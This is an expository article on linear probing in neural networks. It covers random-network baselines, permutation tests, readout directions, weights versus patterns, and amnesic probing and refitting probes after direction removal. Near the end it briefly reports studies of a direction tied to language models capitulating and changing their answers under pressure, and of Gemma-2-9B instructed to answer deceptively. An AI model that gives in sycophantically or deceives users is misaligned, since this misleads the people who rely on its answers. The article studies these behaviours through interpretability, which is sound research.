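Perceptrons with a fixed random first layer date from the early 1960s. In some of the first work on linear probes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) probed a small handwritten-digit classifier before and after training. Before training, the probes' test error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

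The same effect appears with harder images. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) compared linear classifiers on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. A classifier trained on raw pixels correctly identified 3.4% of test images, while one trained on 4,096 features from untrained networks identified 10.3%, even though the raw images had about 37 times as many features. Overfitting can't explain the improvement, because both figures come from test images.

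However, random layers don't seem to pull the members of a group together. In Schilling and colleagues' simulations, random linear maps worsened the GDV, which involves no fitting, by 0.008 on average, and by 0.011 when followed by a sigmoid. Doubling the number of units made no difference. Random layers therefore seem to help mostly because a direction can be fitted to the new combinations of inputs they produce.

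In language models, random layers may not improve class separation. A language model first gives each token a vector called its embedding, which later layers transform. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) found that word classes in an untrained BERT, an early language model, were already partly separated at the embedding layer, and that the random layers after it neither increased nor reduced that separation. When a mask hid the word itself, separability fell from layer to layer.

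Wieting and Kiela (2019) made the most systematic early comparison for text in *No Training Required*. They used random weights to combine pretrained word embeddings into sentence vectors, then fitted a classifier for each of ten tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive. InferSent, an encoder trained on a large hand-labelled dataset, beat the best random encoder by an average of only 1.7 points. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, did 0.4 points worse than the best random encoder, although its older word embeddings put it at a disadvantage.

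Training helped more when the task depended on word order. A classifier that judged whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped was right 69.4% of the time with SkipThought and 62.9% with the best random encoder. A random projection that ignored word order scored 49.8%, about the same as guessing. However, the same projection scored 97.1% at identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, higher than either of the two trained encoders.

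Wieting and Kiela also warn against comparing a large trained encoder with a small baseline. On a question-classification task, averaging the 300-dimensional word embeddings gave 81.5%, but randomly projecting them to 4,096 dimensions before averaging gave 88.8%. Someone who compared a large trained encoder only with the 300-dimensional average would attribute the gain from the added dimensions to training.

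### Choosing a baseline

Researchers use at least four baselines, which answer different questions.

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Could a direction separate the groups before the network processed them? |
| Trained embeddings with random later layers | Did training the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Fully random network | Did training add anything to what the inputs and the network's design provide? |
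| Partly trained checkpoints | When during training did the separation appear? |

Shuffling the labels measures chance alone. A random network keeps the link between the labels and the inputs, so its score also includes whatever the inputs reveal about the labels.

The researcher has to fit a new direction to each random network, using the same points, number of units and regularisation as for the trained one. A direction fitted to the trained network would be meaningless in a network whose units compute something else. The random weights should also follow the trained network's initialisation scheme, because the scale of the weights alone can change a baseline. Schilling and colleagues' random layers slightly worsened the GDV on average, but multiplying the inputs by ten before the sigmoid improved it by 0.031.

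An untrained copy of the reading network would almost certainly separate Bullinaria's 511 training points perfectly, because 300 hidden units can do that for nearly any grouping. A perfect score on those points is therefore not evidence that training created the separation. Comparing the trained and untrained networks would require held-out words or the much larger set of generated ones.

Random rotations of the activations are no use as a baseline for fitted linear scores, because a rotation, like any invertible linear map, leaves B/S unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists random rotations as a possible comparison, and they do suit methods that interpret single units.

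### One hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many methods for interpreting neural networks produce plausible findings even in networks with random weights. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

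The paper proposes a test that works like a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. It applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. All probe scores come from ten-fold cross-validation.

The first task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over all the tokens in a text. The probes used 1,000 sentences, and the baseline was 100 fully random copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.

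A random network can support sentiment classification because even random embeddings give each token its own vector, so the average still depends on which words a review contains. A probe can then learn from its training reviews that the vector for "awful" usually comes with a negative label, so the network only has to keep the words distinguishable.

The result doesn't rule out an effect of training. The trained network's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a difference there.

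The second task was to identify each word's part of speech in 500 sentences, again with BERT and 100 fully random copies. This time BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, but its other layers didn't. The middle layers' advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the 100 baseline networks kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's late layers beat this baseline by about 25 standard deviations.

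The standard deviation here measures how much the random networks differ from one another. If they all score close to 0.38, even a small gain will be many standard deviations. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

A network that passed its embeddings along unchanged would keep their R² of 0.45 and so beat the random layers without adding any information about geography. The trained score would therefore have to exceed 0.45, not just the random layers' score, to show that the later layers improved on the embeddings.

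### The gain over the baseline

A layer that scores no better than a random network may still contain the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech. A probe can read much of that information from the token embeddings, and can still do so after random layers. Comparing a score with chance therefore doesn't separate what the network computed from what was already in its input. The relevant measure is how much the trained network improves on the random one.

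Suppose guessing gives 20%, a random network 80% and a trained network 85%. The trained network is 65 points better than guessing, but training accounts for only 5 of those points. A gain can also be small because there was little room to improve. Here, no network could have beaten the random one by more than 20 points. The paper suggests contrasting such tasks with one whose answer a linear probe can't read from the tokens.

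*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for interpretable features in the dimensions of three language models and an untrained copy of each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the untrained ones between 0.60 and 0.68. The untrained copies' margin over chance was 36% to 52% of the trained models', which the paper attributes to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. Each model had only one untrained copy, so the results don't show how much the untrained scores vary between random copies.

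For geography, the gain is much clearer in larger models. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the full dataset of 39,585 places behind the pythia-160m test and scored the probes on held-out places. The table gives R² for latitude and longitude.

| Activations | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the name's last token | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.56 |
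| Average embedding of all the name's tokens | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.53 / 0.60 |
| Best later layer, chosen on validation data | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

The second row matters because most names have several tokens, and the last one may be a meaningless fragment. Combining the tokens explains little of the gain, so most of it must come from the later layers.

Barenholtz also asks whether these scores require anything beyond word associations. As a baseline, he used static word vectors, which summarise which words appear near each word in ordinary text and don't change with context. Averaging the vectors over a place's name gave an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish between places with the same name, reached 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B but below Llama-2-7B. This baseline shows how much of the result simple associations could explain,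 but not what a network could do without training, because static vectors also come from training on text.

A high R² here mostly means that a probe can identify which country a place is in. Predicting the average coordinates of the correct country for every place would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of static word vectors. Training therefore added some geographic detail within countries, but much less than the overall scores suggest.

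### Watching the separation appear

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used them to study whether the language model OLMo 3 32B could locate a change to its own activations. They gave the model nine numbered sentences and added a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector to the activations of one sentence. They then tested whether the model could identify the altered sentence, and whether a linear probe at the end of the prompt could. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

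Before training, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Random weights were therefore enough to carry some trace of the change to the end of the prompt. A separate test used three random networks, with a stronger change and no question in the prompt. In that test, a probe could still detect the trace 256 tokens later, with 21.5% accuracy.

After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe's accuracy on the original task was 98.3%, so most of the separation appeared early in training. Rubin and colleagues caution that scaling the added vector to the size of the activations may not make it equally disruptive at every checkpoint, so part of the increase could come from the intervention itself. At 8.4 billion tokens, the model's own answers were still at chance. In the finished base model, the probe's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 99.1%, but the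 model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

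## Does the network use the separating direction?

Training can create a separation that doesn't affect the network's output. Only some directions in activation space affect later layers, and a discriminant score doesn't distinguish these from the rest. In a network with a single hidden layer, such as the reading network, the output weights show which directions affect the output.

### The network's own output weights

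Each output unit of the reading network applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of the hidden activations minus a threshold, so its output rises and falls with a point's projection onto the unit's 300 weights. Subtracting the weights for short "i" from those for long "i" gives the network's readout direction for the two vowels, the direction along which its output weights distinguish them.

B/S along this direction is only 0.72, but points near the border must have borderline outputs, and the words that Bullinaria found there are plausible borderline cases. They include exceptions such as "pint", regular words such as "hive" that resemble an exception ("give"), and "wind", which has two pronunciations.

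He then damaged the network by shrinking all its weights and thresholds by the same factor. The points moved across the plot roughly in parallel, so those nearest the border tended to cross it first. Most of these were uncommon exception words, and the damaged network often pronounced them as if they were regular, as people with surface dyslexia do. The readout direction therefore helped explain errors the network made.

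With 76 output units, the network's outputs depend on at most 76 directions. At least 224 of the 300 dimensions have no effect on any output, but CDA can still use them if they help separate the groups. A network with only 30 hidden units and 76 output units would normally use every dimension.

### What the angles mean

Bullinaria measured the angles between the fitted directions and the readout direction. With 300 hidden units, the CDA direction was at 113° and the adjusted direction at 63°. With 30 units, the angles were 24° and 3°, which fits his view that spare units make fitted directions less reliable.

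An angle of 113° is equivalent to 67°, because multiplying all of a direction's weights by −1 leaves B/S unchanged, which makes the sign arbitrary. Random directions in 300 dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart, with a standard deviation of about 3.3°, so angles of 67° and 63° are seven or eight standard deviations from the angle expected by chance. The fitted directions were therefore related to the readout direction, though still far from it.

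Angles between weight vectors can also mislead when hidden units are correlated. Suppose two units always have the same value. The weights (0, 1) and (2, −1) then give identical projections for every word, although the angle between them is 117°.

Correlating the projected values avoids this problem. Bullinaria doesn't report the correlations, but those involving CDA can be calculated from his scores. CDA is equivalent to a regression on the labels, so the correlation between its projection and any other is the square root of the ratio of their B/S scores, provided that both scores come from the same points. If the 0.72 comes from the generated words, where CDA scored 0.83, the correlation is √(0.72/0.83) = 0.93. If it comes from the 511 training points, where CDA scored 0.98, the correlation is 0.86. Either way, the projections agree much better than one would expect from an angle of 67°.

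Most of this agreement comes from the gap between the two vowels. Among words with the same vowel, the correlation is the square root of the ratio of the B/W scores, which is 0.73 for the generated words but only 0.23 for the training points. A direction can therefore sort the training words into the right groups but be a poor measure of how close each one is to being mispronounced.

### Weights and patterns

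Correlated units also make it hard to tell from a direction's weights which units represent a distinction. In a 2014 paper on brain imaging, Haufe and colleagues distinguished between the weights that extract a signal and the pattern of activity that carries it.

Suppose unit 1 is 1 for long vowels and −1 for short ones, plus noise, and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The weights (1, −1) cancel the noise, so B/S is 1. The two weights are equally large, although unit 2 alone can't distinguish the vowels. If unit 2 contained the noise at half strength, its weight would have to double to −2. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that the unwanted variation largely determines the direction of the weights in a linear model.

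To recover the pattern, one multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the units. If the signal and the noise both have variance 1, unit 1 has variance 2, unit 2 has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. The pattern is then

(2 × 1 − 1 × 1, 1 × 1 − 1 × 1) = (1, 0),

so only unit 1 varies with the vowel.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, with two groups, the pattern for the CDA direction is always proportional to the difference between the group means, d = m₁ − m₂. The CDA direction is W⁻¹d, and the total scatter S is W plus a multiple of ddᵀ, so the pattern SW⁻¹d is a multiple of d.

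Mehrafarin and Konstas found large differences between weights and patterns. Across their 150 probes, the pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with the mean difference, but only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen with the weights. The weights also varied more than the patterns from one training fold to another.

Neither the discriminant's weights nor its pattern can show what the network uses. In the two-unit example, a network with output weights (1, −1) would respond to changes in unit 2, although unit 2 isn't part of the pattern. A network with output weights (0, 1) would respond only to the noise, even if its hidden layer separated the vowels well.

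### Contribution analysis

Sanger's contribution analysis (1989) was an early attempt to account for output weights. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, describe a contribution as the product of three numbers: a unit's activation, its weight to an output unit, and the sign of the correct output. A positive contribution pushes the output towards its target. If the correct output is positive, a unit with activation 0.9 and weight 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with activation 0.2 and weight 3 contributes 0.6.

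Shultz and Elman applied PCA to the contributions in networks whose inputs also connected directly to the outputs. Some of these networks learned to judge whether the sum of two numbers was greater than, less than or equal to a third. The hidden unit mainly distinguished equal from unequal cases, and the network could add without it. An analysis of hidden activations alone would have missed the direct connections.

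Contributions are unsuitable for a discriminant score if the groups are the targets themselves, because each contribution includes the target's sign. A unit with a constant activation of 1 and a weight of 1 contributes 1 when the target is positive and −1 when it is negative, so its B/S is 1 even though its activation never changes. Shultz and Elman suggest that leaving out the sign may sometimes be better, since the network has no access to the target when it processes an input.

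Bullinaria used contributions to study how networks withstand damage. In a simple model with more than about 150 hidden units, no single contribution was large enough that removing it would reverse an output. Each unit may therefore look unimportant when removed alone, even though the units together produce the output.

### Information that the task doesn't require

Networks can also retain information that is useless for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A second set of the same size had mixed tenses.

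Probes identified tense about equally well whether the encoder was trained on the past tense alone or on mixed tenses. For one encoder, accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, the probes scored only 61% to 64%, but the kind of training still made little difference.

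In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although the task did not depend on it. Smaller hidden layers lowered the probe's accuracy without affecting performance on the task. Similarly, Wiles and Ollila's smaller network lost the separation by number of objects.

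### Changing the activations

A more direct test is to change the activations along a direction and measure the output. In the reading network, the effect on the output can be calculated from the angle between the CDA and readout directions, without an experiment. Moving a point along the CDA direction changes the difference between the two output sums by cos 67° = 0.39 times as much as moving it the same distance along the readout direction. For a random direction, the figure would typically be about 0.06.

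The sign of each direction matters here, unlike in a comparison of scores. If Bullinaria had oriented both directions so that long vowels scored higher, an angle of 113° between them would mean that moving a word's activations towards the long vowels along the CDA direction shifted the network's output towards the short vowel.

Later layers in a deep network are nonlinear, so researchers have to test by experiment whether the network uses a direction. One way is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions in three language models, from a regularised version of CDA to the plain difference between group means. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

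The directions that best detected truthfulness moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For positive and negative sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and some directions between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

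### Amnesic probing

Researchers can also remove a direction v from the activations. If v has length 1, subtracting (x · v)v from each activation vector x leaves a vector with no component along v. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from BERT and measured how well it could still predict words. The method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a linear probe, removes the directions that probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until a new probe does little better than guessing the most common label. As a control, the study removed the same number of random directions. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94% before any removal.

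| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

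A probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but removing the information about them did not hurt the network's performance. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six cases are too few to rule out a correlation.

In these tests, BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When that word was masked, removing the phrase-ending directions lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The null result for phrase boundaries therefore depends partly on the task.

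The largest drops are also hard to interpret, because removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the test for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). For grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP chose.

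They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, based on the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the rest. Removing detailed parts of speech this way took only 45 directions and lowered word accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. The information seems to matter for predicting words, but accuracy fell by 29 points, compared with 82 in the original study.

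### Refitting the probe after removal

Many studies remove only the single direction that a probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this can't test whether the network needs the information.

Suppose a layer records a property y in two units, so the activation vector is (y, y), and the probe uses only the first unit. Removing that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can still read y from the second unit. The removal disrupts the network's output if later layers read the first unit, and has no effect if they read the second. Because y is still in the layer in both cases, neither result shows whether the network needs it.

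Refitting the probe after the removal exposes the problem. Jiang trained small networks with four layers of 128 units on three tasks:

- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even
- **Permutations:** which of six possible orders results from a series of rearrangements of three objects
- **Brackets:** how deeply nested the current position is, up to ten levels

Jiang tested 60 networks, with four trained copies of each of five designs for each task. The designs were a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 (which update a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

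Removing one direction nevertheless reduced the bracket networks' accuracy by up to about a third, while the parity and permutation networks lost at most 4.9%. The usual interpretation would be that the bracket networks used the removed information and the others didn't.

Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions, stopping earlier if a new probe fell to chance. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each design lost, with the loss from removing an equal number of random directions in brackets. The bracket task's figures are for 32 directions because removing 100 random directions did serious damage on that task.

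| Design | Parity | Permutations | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95% (0%) | 97% (4%) | 83% (4%) |
| Mamba | 46% (0%) | 97% (1%) | 56% (3%) |
| Mamba-2 | 97% (0%) | 98% (2%) | 67% (1%) |
| LSTM | 97% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 57% (28%) |
| GRU | 78% (2%) | 85% (3%) | 73% (14%) |

The parity and permutation networks depended heavily on directions that had seemed unimportant when tested one at a time. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because an appendix reports single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, although the stated maximum is 4.9%.

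Most of the removals were also incomplete. The LSTMs lost nearly all their above-chance accuracy on parity, but a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's argument, that loss can't show that the network needed the information, since it was still there. Probes fell to chance in all four copies only for Mamba and Mamba-2 on parity and Mamba-2 on permutations. The two Mamba-2 results are therefore the clearest evidence that a network needed the removed information.

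The clearest evidence that a network does not use the separating direction comes from one of the Mamba networks. After INLP removed 23 directions, a new probe identified parity only 51.4% of the time, yet the network solved the task as well as before.

Larger pretrained models showed similar effects on parity. Removing up to 256 of 768 dimensions eliminated 89% of Mamba-130M's above-chance accuracy and 71% of Pythia-160M's, while removing random directions eliminated 1% and 2%. But across both models and the parity and bracket tasks, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 trained copies.

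Removing the probe's direction didn't always do the most harm in the layer where the probe was most accurate. For brackets in Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate in the last layer, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there eliminated only 0.7% of above-chance accuracy. Four layers earlier, removal eliminated 46%.

Activations may also vary so little along a probe direction that removing it barely changes them. In Mamba-130M's last layer, they varied no more along the parity direction than along a random one, so Jiang discounts the 0.02% loss from removing it. CDA directions can have the same problem.

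Removing only the direction of the mean difference can be enough to remove a two-group distinction in linear form. This makes the group means equal, so B/S becomes 0 in every direction for the points used to calculate those means. In the earlier two-unit example, removing the CDA direction (1, −1) still leaves a B/S of 0.2, whereas removing the pattern (1, 0) leaves only noise. The number of directions INLP needs to remove therefore does not measure how many directions carry the information.

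### What null and positive results permit

If removing one direction has no effect, the output doesn't depend on that direction at that layer, but the network may use another copy of the information. If a probe refitted after the removal also performs at chance, the network doesn't need the information in linear form at that layer. It may still use a nonlinear form, or it may have finished using the information earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries.

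*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports tests of this in language models that give in and change their answers. In one model, a direction predicted capitulation with a score of 0.632, well above the scores for shuffled labels, but removing it had no effect on behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in another model also had no effect, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. A significant permutation test is not evidence that a model uses the direction, but the two null results don't prove that the information went unused in those models.

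If removing the separating directions changes the output more than removing random directions does, the output depends on something in them, though not necessarily on the named property. Elazar and colleagues tested whether the property itself mattered by removing it from BERT's activations, supplying the correct labels, and retraining the later layers. Word-prediction accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably destroyed other information too.

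Replacing activations instead of removing them tests whether they are sufficient to produce an output. Jiang took Mamba-130M's activation vector one layer from the end on one parity problem and substituted it for the corresponding vector on another. This moved the output 97.5% of the way to the first problem's answer. Because the swap was so late in the network and replaced the whole vector, it doesn't identify the direction responsible.

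Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to analyze a direction that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. Of the 16 features most closely aligned with the direction, only two were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

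When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked highly both for the probe and for influence on the model's answer, 13% to 27% of its true-or-false answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. The larger effect of the first group is not surprising, because those features were chosen partly for their influence. The 6% result is more informative, because it means that much of what the probe used had little influence on the model.

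Even the shared features didn't simply control honesty. The model was told to answer deceptively and was right 40% of the time. In one test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, without making the model more accurate.
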